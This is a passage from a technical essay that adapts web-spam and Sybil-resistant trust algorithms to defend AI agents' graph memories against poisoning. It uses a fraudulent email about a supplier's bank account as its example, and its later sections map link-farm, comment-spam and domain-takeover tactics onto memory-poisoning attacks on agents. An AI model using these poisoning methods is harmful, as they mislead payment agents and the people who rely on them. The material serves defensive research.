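Using the directory saved Wu and colleagues from reviewing 20,005 sites by hand, but 95 of the seeds were known spam sites. Their results improved somewhat when they kept only the half of the seeds in each topic with the highest trust scores. Gyöngyi and colleagues chose their 178 seeds carefully, but so small a set may have missed whole subjects. An agent memory would face the same choice between a large seed set that includes some bad entries and a small one that may leave subjects out. If a company had checked its supplier records but not its customer records,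 supplier relations would score higher overall, even if the customer relations were just as reliable.

### EigenTrust and pre-trusted peers

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, applied similar mathematics to file sharing the year before TrustRank. In a peer-to-peer network, users download files directly from one another's computers, and some peers share fake files. EigenTrust scores the peers instead of the files because a malicious peer can produce an almost unlimited number of fake files.

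Each peer keeps count of its satisfactory and unsatisfactory downloads from every other peer. The difference between the two is its local rating of that peer, with negative values set to zero. Each peer's ratings are then scaled to add up to one, so that no peer can gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. With w(i,k) for the scaled rating that peer i gives to peer k, the overall trust in peer k is

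t(k) = c · Σ w(i,k) · t(i) + (1 − c) · p(k)

The weights p(k) are positive only for pre-trusted peers, such as those run by the network's designers or earliest users. These peers serve the same purpose as TrustRank's seeds. A peer that has given no positive ratings passes its trust to them.

Pre-trusted peers are necessary because a group of malicious peers can give one another high ratings. A random walk that only followed ratings would never leave such a group once it entered, and the group would accumulate trust. Restarting the walk at pre-trusted peers takes it out of the group. Kamvar and colleagues therefore warn that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious group, and they suggest choosing very few.

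They simulated a network in which 40% of the peers belonged to such a group and always served fakes. EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. The remaining fakes were mostly due to mistakes by honest peers, which the simulation set at a rate of 5%. The network was small, with 60 ordinary good peers and three pre-trusted ones. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues later confirmed that EigenTrust works well against three kinds of attack, but found that it does poorly against one that combines two types of malicious peer.

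EigenTrust, like TrustRank, can't distinguish unknown parties from dishonest ones. A peer that nobody has dealt with and a peer that has cheated everyone both end up with ratings of zero. To give newcomers a chance, the system sends 10% of downloads to peers with no trust. That risk is tolerable when the worst outcome is a corrupted song, but it would not be for a company sending 10% of its payments to unverified accounts.

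EigenTrust's ratings are better evidence than web links in that they record how a transaction turned out. An agent memory could collect similar evidence if suppliers confirmed that payments had arrived. But a supplier's complaint would come too late to stop the first fraudulent payment, because the supplier complains only after the money fails to arrive.

Some agent memories instead trust every agent at first. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) starts each agent at a score of 1.0, which is full trust, lowers the score for bad behavior, and blocks the agent from writing when it falls below 0.3. A contradictory write lowers the score by at most 0.02, and later signals count for less. By the published formula, an agent could therefore make about 40 contradictory writes before losing access, while the fraud against Alder Paper needs only one.

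### Trust seeds in an agent's memory

The web papers suggest that a trust seed for agent memory should be a source that somebody has checked, that an identifiable party controls, and that connects to much of what the agent needs to know. The company's vendor file fits well because the finance department maintains it, outsiders can't edit it, and it covers every supplier. Contracts and documents that the operator has loaded into memory are similar.

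A user's own statements are also natural seeds, but they cover less. When Fei and colleagues restarted the walk only at a user's own nodes, recall@5 fell from 39.5% to 21.2% even without an attack. Tools make poor seeds if they relay other people's messages. The mail tool returned the email about account 9902 accurately, but trusting the tool would mean trusting every sender.

A record should not be trusted on its wording alone. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that trust scores inferred from content are easy to game, because a false statement gets a high score if it sounds confident. Its alternative is to use the lower of a content score and a provenance score, so that good writing cannot raise a record's trust above its provenance score.

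Inverse PageRank and ordinary PageRank give the same ranking in a memory graph that the walk can cross in both directions, because reversing the links changes nothing. That ranking favors well-connected nodes, which a writer can create by mentioning many entities in one document, much as the spammers did by copying the Open Directory. It seems safer to let a person decide which sources are eligible and use the graph only to decide which of them to check first. Reviewers can also adapt the idea of giving priority to pages that searchers will see by starting with the suppliers that receive the most money.

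*TripleGrader* (2026) describes human review as the usual way to validate extracted relations. Annotators read the source sentence and judge whether the relation represents it accurately. This catches extraction errors, but the relation between Alder Paper and account 9902 would pass, because the email does contain that claim. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to verify relations against several sources where possible, which might expose the false account.

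It also takes longer. Gao and colleagues split the work into identifying the entity and validating the relation, and estimate the total as

cost = (number of entities × time to identify one) + (number of relations × time to validate one)

Relations about the same entity are faster to check together because annotators have to identify the entity only once. One annotator checked 50 relations about 11 entities in much less time than 50 relations about 50 entities. For an agent's memory, this favors reviewing everything about one entity, such as a supplier, in a single sitting.

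Human review still takes many hours. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) estimates that three people would need a combined 2,500 hours to each check 10,000 entity names, at five minutes per name. At the same pace, one person would need more than 8,000 hours to check 100,000 relations.

Language models are far cheaper. The agent in *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) looks up evidence with tools and checks a relation for $0.006 to $0.011 on average, so 100,000 relations would cost roughly $600 to $1,100. But Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello found in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (2026) that when models judged relations from what they had learned in training, estimates of a graph's accuracy were off by up to 45%. The researchers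 used models only to decide how to sample and kept human annotators for the final labels. Private facts are harder still to check, because a model's training data is unlikely to include something like a supplier's bank account. A model could compare the account with the vendor file, but it would then rely on a source that a person has to vouch for.

Approving a source therefore takes much less work than approving relations one at a time. An auditor can examine how the finance department verifies changes to the vendor file, for example by calling suppliers on a number already on record, and that one review supports every account in the file. But the approval has to be renewed, because a source can stop being trustworthy. Wu and colleagues point out that a spammer can take over the expired domain of a trusted site. A vendor file would similarly lose its value as a seed if the department began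 copying new account numbers straight from emails.

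## Spreading distrust back from known bad sources

When the reviewer in the seven-page example found that page 5 was spam, TrustRank used the finding only to keep page 5 from becoming a seed. A payment agent could make similarly little use of a bank's report that account 9902 belongs to a fraudster. The report should also count against whoever supplied the account number, and perhaps against anyone who vouched for that supplier. Several algorithms spread distrust this way, but they assume that each party makes its own links, which is often untrue in a graph memory.

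### Why distrust runs against the links

The owner of a page chooses which pages it links to but can't control which pages link to it. A link to spam is therefore evidence against the page that contains the link. Spammers often link to good pages, so a link from spam isn't evidence against the page it points to. If distrust followed links forward, a spammer could ruin a bank's ranking by linking to the bank.

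Anti-Trust Rank (2006) applies this idea by running TrustRank with every link reversed and restarting the walk at known spam. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

a(p) = c · Σ a(q)/ι(q) + (1 − c) · b(p)

Here a(p) is the distrust in page p, the sum runs over the pages q that p links to, and ι(q) is the number of links to q. The restart weight b(p) is positive only for known spam. Each page divides its distrust equally among the pages that link to it.

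Anti-Trust Rank was tested on 18.5 million pages from a 2002 crawl of British sites. The seeds were 40 spam pages with high PageRank, chosen because many pages lead to such pages in a few links. Checking the results by hand would have taken too long, so a page counted as spam if its address contained a telltale word such as "casino", as 0.28% of the pages did. The pages with the most distrust were generally spam more often than the pages with the least TrustRank. The spam that Anti-Trust Rank found also had more than six times the average PageRank, so searchers were more likely to come across it. Using 80 or 120 seeds improved the results.

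The comparison is a little unfair to TrustRank, since many honest pages also have low TrustRank scores.

### Combining trust and distrust

Wu, Goel and Davison, who designed Topical TrustRank, also tried using both kinds of seed. Finin, Kagal and Olmedilla's *Report on the Models of Trust for the Web Workshop (MTW’06)* summarizes the choices Wu's team explored. For example, a page's distrust can be the sum of all the shares it receives or only the largest share. Summing penalizes a big directory, where a few bad links among thousands may add up to more distrust than one bad link on a small page.

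The combined score that Zhang and colleagues take from this work is 0.1 × TrustRank − 0.9 × Anti-Trust Rank. The seven-page web shows what can go wrong with it. With pages 2 and 4 as trust seeds, page 5 as known spam and c = 0.85, the scores are:

| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Page 5 (bad) | Page 6 (bad) | Page 7 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRank | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
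| Anti-Trust Rank | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Combined | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Page 5 correctly comes last, but the other two spam pages, 6 and 7, come first. Distrust passes from page 5 to page 4, the only page that links to it, and then to page 2, which links to page 4. Pages 6 and 7 receive little or none because distrust doesn't follow page 5's links. Zhang and colleagues found a similar error in an example with eight pages, where a good page received more distrust than a member of a link farm. They write that the combined score does only slightly better than its two parts, and only on one or two criteria.

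Their own method calculates trust and distrust together. A page accepts only a fraction of the trust that its neighbors send, and the fraction shrinks as distrust in the page grows:

accepted fraction = β·t(p) / (β·t(p) + (1 − β)·d(p))

Here t(p) and d(p) are the page's current trust and distrust, and β sets how strongly each limits the other. The method reduces distrust on trusted pages in the same way. In the eight-page example, every good page then has more trust and less distrust than every spam page. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 114,529 British hosts, with 3,169 good seeds and 134 bad ones. At every ranking cutoff they checked, it left fewer spam sites above the cutoff than PageRank, TrustRank or the combined score.

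Spam mass, which Gyöngyi and three co-authors proposed in 2006, needs no list of known spam. It measures how much of a page's PageRank cannot be traced to good pages:

relative spam mass = 1 − g(p)/r(p)

Here r(p) is the page's ordinary PageRank and g(p) is the part that comes from restarts at known good pages. If a page scores 10 and only 1 of that comes from good pages, its relative mass is 0.9. Any list of good pages is incomplete, so the method scales up the listed pages' contribution to estimate that of the whole good web. Gyöngyi and his co-authors examined only pages with high PageRank and found tens of thousands of cases of heavy link spamming in Yahoo's graph of web hosts.

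Flagging only nodes with high PageRank scores would be useful in agent memory. A new supplier with one mention would have a high relative mass but a low PageRank, so the method would not flag it. It would flag an account with fifty mentions if none of them led back to a checked source.

### Is an enemy's enemy a friend?

The links discussed so far all express approval, but some networks also let people express distrust directly. Dalal, in *Spam and Popularity Ratings for Combating Link Spam*, calls these "censure links". Unlike ordinary links, they make it unclear what Ann should think of Carol if Ann distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Carol.

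Suppose Ann distrusts Bob, and Bob distrusts Carol. *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes two defensible ways for Ann to judge Carol. Ann may think Bob's values are the opposite of hers, which makes his distrust a reason to trust Carol. Or she may think Bob has poor judgment, and that Carol must be even worse than Bob if even he looks down on her.

The usual mathematics gives the first answer. Let T be a table of who trusts whom and D a table of who distrusts whom, with a 1 for each stated opinion. When opinions spread only from person to person along these ratings, Guha and colleagues' three models after k steps are:

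- Distrust ignored: Tᵏ
- One step of distrust: Tᵏ · (T − D)
- Many steps of distrust: (T − D)ᵏ

In the second model, trust spreads through k steps, and then the people it reaches state whom they trust and distrust. Nobody passes on a distrusted person's opinions. In the third model, distrust counts as −1 and is multiplied along the chain, so two distrusts make +1 and people trust their enemies' enemies. A loop with an odd number of distrusts can lead people to distrust themselves.

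Guha and colleagues tested the models on Epinions, a review site where users marked one another as trusted or distrusted. The site paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, and many reviewers tried to game this system. The data had 131,829 users and 841,372 ratings, 85% of them positive. For each of 81 variants, the researchers ran 3,250 trials, each time hiding one rating and predicting it from the rest. Always guessing "trust" would be wrong only 15% of the time, so they also reported errors on a balanced set of 996 ratings, where that guess is wrong half the time. The table shows the errors on the balanced set for four of the settings.

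| Setting | Distrust ignored | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust also spreads between people with shared contacts | 18.0% | 14.7% | 18.0% |
| Trust spreads along ratings only | 17.5% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Ratings only, with one cut-off for everyone | 50.0% | 25.1% | 45.2% |
| Ratings only, with long chains discounted | 16.3% | 20.5% | 29.5% |

All of these settings except the third row turn a score into a verdict based on how the user rated other people with similar scores. The variant with the lowest error of all 81 used one step of distrust, and one step did best in all nine settings that did not discount long chains. With discounting, the results were mixed, and in the last row using distrust made predictions worse. Guha and colleagues recommend a single step as robust and easy to compute. Their test measures agreement with users' opinions of other people, and those opinions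 may be wrong about who is honest.

*A novel approach to propagating distrust* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2016) gives a further reason to reject the rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend. In a chain of people who each distrust the next, whether the last one is trusted would depend on whether the number of people is odd or even. A known fraudster could also exploit the rule by denouncing account 9902, which would make the payment agent trust that account more.

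Their solution is to let trust fall to zero but no further:

t(u) = max(0, Σ t(v) · w(v,u))

The weight w(v,u) is positive if v trusts u and negative if v distrusts u, and the person asking has a trust of 1. Anyone who receives more distrust than trust gets a score of zero, and their opinions are ignored. This also stops a distrusted party from passing trust to others, which the combined web score allows because it subtracts distrust only at the end. In the seven-page web, the rule of Borgs and colleagues would have stopped page 5 from passing trust to pages 6 and 7 if page 5 had received enough distrust.

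### Penalties for those who vouch

*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) presents RepuLink, a system that, unlike these censure models, penalizes people who vouch for someone who later cheats. It keeps one network of endorsements, made before any dealings, and another of feedback on actual dealings. Bad feedback about a party also lowers the reputation of its endorsers and of the people who endorsed them.

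The size of each penalty comes from a series:

π = cEs + c²E²s + c³E³s + …

Here π lists everyone's penalties, and E(i,j) is the share of i's endorsements that goes to j. The discount c, between 0 and 1, acts like the continuation probability. The signal s(j) = 1 − e^(−λN(j)) rises from 0 toward 1 as N(j), the total negative feedback on j, grows, and λ sets how fast. The first term penalizes direct endorsers, the second penalizes their endorsers, and so on.

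Suppose an auditor vouches only for a clerk, the clerk vouches only for a supplier, and the supplier cheats badly enough for its signal to be 1. With c = 0.5, the clerk's penalty is 0.5 and the auditor's is 0.25. If the clerk had vouched equally for ten suppliers, the penalties would be 0.05 and 0.025. This is reasonable for a busy clerk, but it also lets a dishonest endorser dilute the penalty by endorsing many honest parties. Anti-Trust Rank instead splits a page's distrust among everyone who links to it, so each backer gets less blame when there are more of them, whereas RepuLink gives every backer the full penalty for their own endorsement.

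A matching series rewards parties for endorsing others that behave well. In a simulation of seven parties over 30 rounds, all started with a score of 0.8, and three had the same 60% rate of positive ratings. Of those three, the one that had endorsed a well-behaved party rose to about 0.87, and the one that had endorsed a cheat fell to about 0.60. The third, a control, had endorsed nobody.

Wu and Konstantinidis then tested RepuLink on ratings from two Bitcoin marketplaces, with 5,881 and 3,783 users. They measured how often each method ranked a high-reputation user above a low-reputation one. Guessing would score 0.50.

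| | Bitcoin OTC | Bitcoin Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| RepuLink, feedback only | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Best other method, feedback only | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RepuLink, feedback and endorsements | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Best other method, feedback and endorsements | 0.73 | 0.77 |

RepuLink did best throughout, but its lead was just as large without endorsements, when there was nobody to pass a penalty back to, so the improvement seems to come mainly from how it scores feedback. The endorsement data is also doubtful evidence because neither marketplace records endorsements. The researchers took links from Epinions instead and matched users across the sites. Their "high" and "low" labels came from the same kind of ratings and endorsement counts, rather than from confirmed fraud.

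An ablation, which switches off parts of a system to see what each contributes, showed that penalties moved a small group of users sharply and left most users' ranks almost unchanged, while rewards reordered users throughout the ranking. Wu and Konstantinidis conclude that rewards do most of the reordering and penalties make targeted corrections. But the ablation measured only how far users moved, not whether either mechanism made the ranking more accurate.

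RepuLink also counts every complaint equally, whoever makes it. A group of fake customers could file complaints against an honest supplier and lower the reputation of everyone who vouched for it. Wu and Konstantinidis leave defending against such attacks to future work.

### Flags weighted by who raises them

Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, does weigh complaints by their source. TrustFlow scores software agents in a marketplace, where other agents hire them for tasks. Each agent has a separate reputation in each subject, such as medicine or law, and other parties can flag it for spam or harmful behavior. In simplified form, the update is

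new reputation = c · (trust received − β · flags received) + (1 − c) · prior + outside evidence

The prior comes from the agent's public content, and outside evidence includes its standing on other platforms. A flag counts for more if it is severe or the reporter has a good reputation. Flags backed by a cryptographic signature count six times as much as other flags.

Seliuchenko proves that the scores converge if c(1 + β) < 1. At c = 0.85, β must be below about 0.176, and TrustFlow uses 0.15. Raising the weight of flags above that limit while keeping the guarantee would require a lower c, so trust would not spread as far.

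In a test with 50 agents, severe flags against two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60% to 66% and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged. Those flags were correct, and none of the four attacks that Seliuchenko simulated used false flags to damage an honest agent's reputation. All four tried to raise a dishonest agent's reputation instead. He acknowledges that the defense depends on accurate and timely flags.

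### When an attacker makes the link

In a graph memory, anyone who writes about Alder Paper can add a link that starts at Alder Paper, whereas on Epinions only Ann can say whom she trusts.

In the supplier example, suppose links point from each source to what it mentions, and from Alder Paper to the two accounts. The bank then reports account 9902, and distrust starts there with c = 0.5.

| How distrust travels | Email | Alder Paper | Vendor file | Account 4417 |
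|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along every link in both directions | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Backward along every link | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Backward from a claim to its source only | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the walk can cross links in both directions, as in HippoRAG 2, the honest supplier, Alder Paper, receives more distrust than the fraudster's email. Following links only backward helps only a little, because the memory software turned that email into a link from Alder Paper to account 9902, and distrust follows the link back to Alder Paper.

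An attacker could exploit this error to harm Alder Paper by linking it to an account that the bank had already reported. This could work even if nobody believed the claim or paid the account, because the distrust alone might lead the agent to withhold real payments to Alder Paper. Dropping every record near a reported account would make the attack more damaging, because it would also remove true records about the supplier.

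### What a memory must record about each link

The last row of the table is fair because distrust reaches only the source that made the claim. This requires the memory to record who asserted each relation, separately from the entity that the relation describes. Graphiti's pointers from facts to messages are a good start, but someone can forge the name on a message. If the fraudster signs the email as Alder Paper and the memory accepts the signature, the system will again distrust the supplier. The record therefore needs either an identity that the system has verified or a note that it could not verify one.

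Distrust propagation also has to distinguish the author of a claim from whoever passed it on. Penalizing the mail tool, for example, would cast doubt on messages from every other supplier. The language model that extracted the relation should not be penalized either, unless the email never made the claim and the extraction is at fault. An auditor can check this only if the memory has kept the original text. Links that software adds because two names look alike are nobody's claim, so no blame should spread through them.

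The meaning of a link also matters. Suppose a clerk writes, "Do not pay account 9902, it is a scam." An extractor that records only that the clerk mentioned the account would link the clerk to the fraudster, and distrust would spread back to the clerk for giving the warning. The memory needs to store whether a writer asserted, endorsed, mentioned or disputed a claim.

The date of an endorsement helps show how much blame the endorser deserves. A manager who approved a supplier years before criminals took over its mailbox deserves less blame than one who approved the new account last week. RepuLink's penalty does not make this distinction because it depends on total complaints and existing endorsements, regardless of their dates.

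Fraud reports need the same treatment as other claims, since a false report can also poison a memory. The bank's report about account 9902 should count for more than an anonymous one, and if the bank withdraws its report, the memory should be able to reverse the report's effects. Summaries and facts derived from the email are a separate problem, because distrust has to spread forward from the email to them.

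Even with all this recorded, the penalty may barely hinder the fraudster, because distrust attaches to the address that sent the email and a new address is usually free.

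## How attackers gain trust, and how far that can be limited

If new email addresses are free, the fraudster behind account 9902 can write to the payment agent under ten names, repeat the false account in every message, and abandon any name that the bank reports. Spammers did much the same with web pages. How much trust a group of fake nodes can gain depends on where the random walk restarts and how much trust honest nodes pass into the group.

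### What a link farm adds to a score

In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out which link farm structure gives its target page the highest PageRank. In that structure, k helper pages link only to the target, the target links back to them, and every link the spammer has obtained from outside points directly to the target.

Let t be the target's score, h the score of each helper and N the number of pages on the web. Let λ be the score that arrives at the target from outside the farm. Each helper gets an equal share of the target's score, plus its share of restarts:

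h = c · t/k + (1 − c)/N

The target gets λ, whatever the k helpers pass on, and its own share of restarts:

t = λ + c · k · h + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = λ + c²t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

Since 1 − c² = (1 − c)(1 + c), the solution is

t = λ/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

This formula agrees with the theorem in *Link Spam Alliances*. The theorem has cλ where this formula has λ, because its λ is measured before multiplying by c.

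The term containing k is the part of the target's score that grows with the size of the farm. At c = 0.85, each helper adds about 0.46/N. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, so a target with 1,000 helpers and no outside links scores about 3,000 times as much.

The λ term describes how the farm amplifies score from outside. A surfer who reaches the target moves to a helper and returns with probability c², or 0.72, and may then repeat the loop. The expected number of visits to the target is therefore 1 + c² + c⁴ + … = 1/(1 − c²), or about 3.6. At c = 0.5, it is 1.33.

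Now suppose that the walk restarts only at trust seeds, as in TrustRank, and that the farm contains none of them. The restart terms disappear from both equations, which leaves

t = λ/(1 − c²)

One helper now does as much for the target as ten thousand. Here λ is the leaked trust, which the farm still multiplies by 3.6. An honest page that gets no visits back from the pages it links to would need 3.6 times as much incoming trust to match the target.

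Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that under ordinary PageRank, two spammers both gain if their targets link to each other and stop linking back to helpers. The same arrangement works on leaked trust. If each target receives λ from outside, its trust t satisfies t = λ + ct, so t = λ/(1 − c), or about 6.7λ when c = 0.85. No group can accumulate more than its combined leaked trust divided by 1 − c, because a surfer who enters the group makes at most 1/(1 − c) visits there, on average, before restarting.

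A ratio close to that limit can help reveal collusion, but it isn't proof. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that bloggers who often link to one another produce the same pattern.

The supplier graph is different from a web farm because the walk can cross its links in both directions. Suppose the fraudster sends ten emails instead of one, and each mentions Alder Paper and account 9902. With c = 0.5, the scores are:

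| Restart at | Fraudulent emails | Account 4417 (true) | Account 9902 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes equally | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| All nodes equally | 10 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Vendor file | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Vendor file | 10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

When the walk can restart at any node, nine more emails turn a tie into a three-to-one lead for the false account, 9902. When it restarts at the vendor file, even a thousand extra emails wouldn't help the false account, because the trust that leaves Alder Paper is divided among the emails. The extra emails do slightly reduce the true account's score, because they take trust that it would otherwise receive.

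### How spammers got links from good pages

Once farm size stops mattering, a spammer has to find more leaked trust. Blog comments were an easy source. In the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (Davison, 2005), Mishne, Carmel and Lempel describe simple programs that visited random blogs and left comments linking to the spammer's page. Blogs tended to rank well, so the links were valuable. Google, Yahoo and MSN had just agreed on a "nofollow" tag for links that search engines should not pass any score through. Adoption was slow, and even the Yahoo search blog that had announced the tag wasn't using it yet.

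Other spammers attracted links with honey pots, which Gyöngyi and colleagues describe as useful pages with hidden links to spam. The useful content could be a copy of a well-known web directory.

Spammers also bought links. Google's current spam policies prohibit exchanging money, goods or services for links meant to improve rankings. This includes sending somebody a free product in return for a review with a link. Advertisers may still pay for links if the site tags the links so that they carry no ranking credit.

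Attackers can inherit links by buying an expired domain, because other sites' links to it remain for some time after its owner lets it lapse. One of Google's examples is casino content on a site that used to belong to an elementary school. Researchers had described the tactic by 2005, but it was still growing when Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against it.

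The same announcement covered pages that a third party places on a reputable site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, such as a page about the "best casinos" on a medical site. This tactic works because Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. When Google suspects abuse, staff review that part of the site and may penalize the pages. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't apply such penalties but may rank that part of the site on its own merits.

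Each of these tactics has a counterpart in agent memory, though researchers have demonstrated some more fully than others:

| Tactic on the web | Counterpart in agent memory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Links in comments | An outsider's message attaches a false relation to a trusted entity | Demonstrated: ShadowMerge did this from an ordinary user account |
| Pages on reputable sites | False content arrives through a trusted tool or a shared document | Partly demonstrated: MemoryDojo planted instructions, though not false facts, in a tool result |
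| Useful pages as bait | Other writers cite a helpful document that also contains a false relation | Analogy: KEPo mixes a false claim with true history, but doesn't rely on anyone citing it |
| Bought links | Somebody pays a trusted writer to confirm a false relation | Analogy |
| Expired domains | An attacker takes over the email domain, user account or tool of a trusted source | Analogy |

The demonstrated attacks show only that planted content can enter a memory and be retrieved later. ShadowMerge and MemoryDojo didn't test memories that compute trust from trusted seeds, so they don't show how much trust would reach planted content.

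The web's remedies carry over fairly well to agent memory. A memory could store a relation from an unknown sender but pass no trust through it, as search engines do with a nofollow link. It could also score each contributor to a shared document separately, as Google may separate one part of a site from the rest. Takeovers are harder to handle. If Alder Paper's old email domain lapses and a fraudster buys it, a message from that domain will pass any check based only on the address. The operator would have to notice that the domain had a new owner, or confirm every change of bank details through another channel.

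### Why some scores reward fake identities

The fraudster's ten senders are Sybil identities, meaning fake identities run by the same party. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score can make such identities useless. A score is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabeling the nodes doesn't change it. Such a score depends only on the pattern of links, not on who anyone is.

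To prove this, suppose an attacker creates a fake copy of every node in the network and links the copies to one another the same way the originals are linked. The network now consists of two identical halves. A score that ignores nodes' names must give each copy the same value as its original, so one of the attacker's fakes ties with the most trusted node.

The proof shows that adjusting a symmetric score's formula can't repair it, although nobody would copy the whole web to climb a ranking and real link farms get results with far fewer pages. PageRank is symmetric when its random walk is equally likely to restart at any node. Trust seeds break the symmetry because the walk restarts at the real vendor file, which the auditor approved, and not at a perfect copy of it. Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which nonsymmetric scores, based on paths or flows through the network, are safe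 from Sybil identities.

Even with trust seeds, an attacker can use a single fake to create the loop that multiplies leaked trust by 3.6. The loop works because personalized PageRank counts every visit to a node. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) instead scores a node by the probability p that a walk reaches it before the first restart, so returning the walk to the node doesn't raise its score.

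The name comes from the hitting time, which is the number of steps the walk takes to reach the node for the first time, including any restarts on the way. Its expected value is

(1 − p)/((1 − c)p)

A higher p always means a shorter hitting time, so both give the same ranking.

Hopcroft and Sheldon prove several limits on what a node can achieve by changing its own outgoing links. It can't change its own score. It can lower another node's score, but only by removing the part that came from walks that reached the manipulating node first, so it can't overtake a node with at least twice its score. It can catch up with or overtake at most 1/((1 − c)γ) nodes whose scores are at least 1 + γ times its own. For nodes with scores at least 50% higher, the limit is 13 nodes at c = 0.85, however large the network.

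Fake identities can still help an attacker if the walk may restart at any node. With enough fakes, the attacker can capture most restarts and send the walk from there to a single target. Restarting only at a fixed set of trusted nodes prevents this too.

*Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) compares the best attack on each kind of score. Each attack also involves withdrawing any support for others or, where scores are averages, rating others at zero.

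| Score | Best use of fake identities |
|---|---|
| PageRank | As many as possible, each in a loop with the attacker |
| Hitting time, restarting anywhere | As many as possible, each linking to the attacker |
| Average of all ratings | As many as possible, each giving the attacker top marks |
| Personalized PageRank | One, in a loop with the attacker |
| Hitting time, restarting at one chosen node | None |

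In a simulated market of 500 participants who had each rated 50 others, a single fake moved an attacker up by about 70 places on average under Personalized PageRank. Attackers barely moved when the market used personalized hitting time instead.

In a second set of simulations, with 100 real participants, Liu and colleagues measured how often the honest ones chose a partner who then delivered. Personalized hitting time did best once attackers made up more than 4% of participants in a sparse network, or more than 10% in a dense one. With fewer attackers, other scores did slightly better, and a plain average of ratings did best in dense networks.

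These results assume that no honest participant ever vouches for a fake. They don't cover how an attacker gets the first honest link, and a hitting-time score doesn't reduce the trust that arrives through it. The benefit for agent memory also depends on c. At c = 0.5, the setting in HippoRAG 2, a loop can raise a score by at most a third, so hitting times have much less inflation to remove. The guarantees cover only a node's own outgoing links, but a fraudster writing to agent memory can also create links that start at Alder Paper.

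### Limiting the fakes behind each honest link

Researchers have also used social networks to limit Sybil identities. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and connect them all to one another, but a real user has to accept a friendship with a fake account. Friendships between real and fake accounts are called attack edges. If there are few of them, a short random walk from a real user seldom reaches the fake accounts.

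SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, uses the bottleneck to decide whether one user should accept another. Both users trace long random paths through the network, and the first accepts the second if their paths cross. Real users' paths usually cross, but paths from fakes mostly stay among the fakes. In a network of n real users with few enough attack edges, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √n · log n fakes per attack edge. SybilLimit, from 2008, cut this to the order of log n. With a million users, ignoring constant factors, the number falls from about 20,000 fakes per attack edge to about 20.

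*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, presents SybilRank, which is closer to TrustRank and is designed for companies that can see their whole network. SybilRank gives initial trust to accounts that staff have verified and spreads it along friendships. It has no restarts, so if it ran long enough, trust would reach both real and fake accounts in proportion to their number of friends. It therefore stops after about log n rounds, when trust has spread among the real users but little has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts have no advantage, and ranks the accounts by the result.

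The number of fakes that rank above real users is again on the order of log n per attack edge. This guarantee depends on trust spreading quickly and evenly among the real users, and on the attack edges landing on them at random.

Tuenti, a large Spanish social network, tried SybilRank on its own users. Of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most likely to be fake, about 90% deserved suspension, Cao and colleagues report. Of the accounts that staff inspected because of user reports, only about 5% were fake. SybilRank therefore made better use of the inspectors' time. The figures don't show how many fakes it missed, but those would tend to be the ones with the most friends among real users.

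Both assumptions have drawn criticism. In 2010 Bimal Viswanath and co-authors analyzed SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar systems, and found that, despite their different designs, all four in effect rank accounts by how well connected they are to the trusted account. The systems find the community around that account and treat everyone outside it as suspect. If real users form several separate communities, those in a distant one look much like fakes. An attacker can also do better by befriending accounts close to the trusted one than by befriending accounts at random. Cao and colleagues address the problem of separate communities by choosing verified accounts from many of them, but this requires staff to know where the communities are.

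Evidence from real attackers also weakens the assumption of a bottleneck. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) found that fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, did not form tightly knit groups, and that many had befriended real users instead. Boshmaf (2016) responds to this behavior with *Íntegro*, a system that predicts which real users are likely to accept a fake account's friend request and gives their friendships less weight. In a trial at Tuenti, its precision in finding fakes was up to ten times SybilRank's.

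New accounts pose a separate problem because they have few friendships to analyze. SybilEdge, the method in *Friend or Faux* (2020), looks at whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond, since people respond differently to fake accounts and real users. On Facebook's network, it performed well even for accounts that had sent only a few requests.

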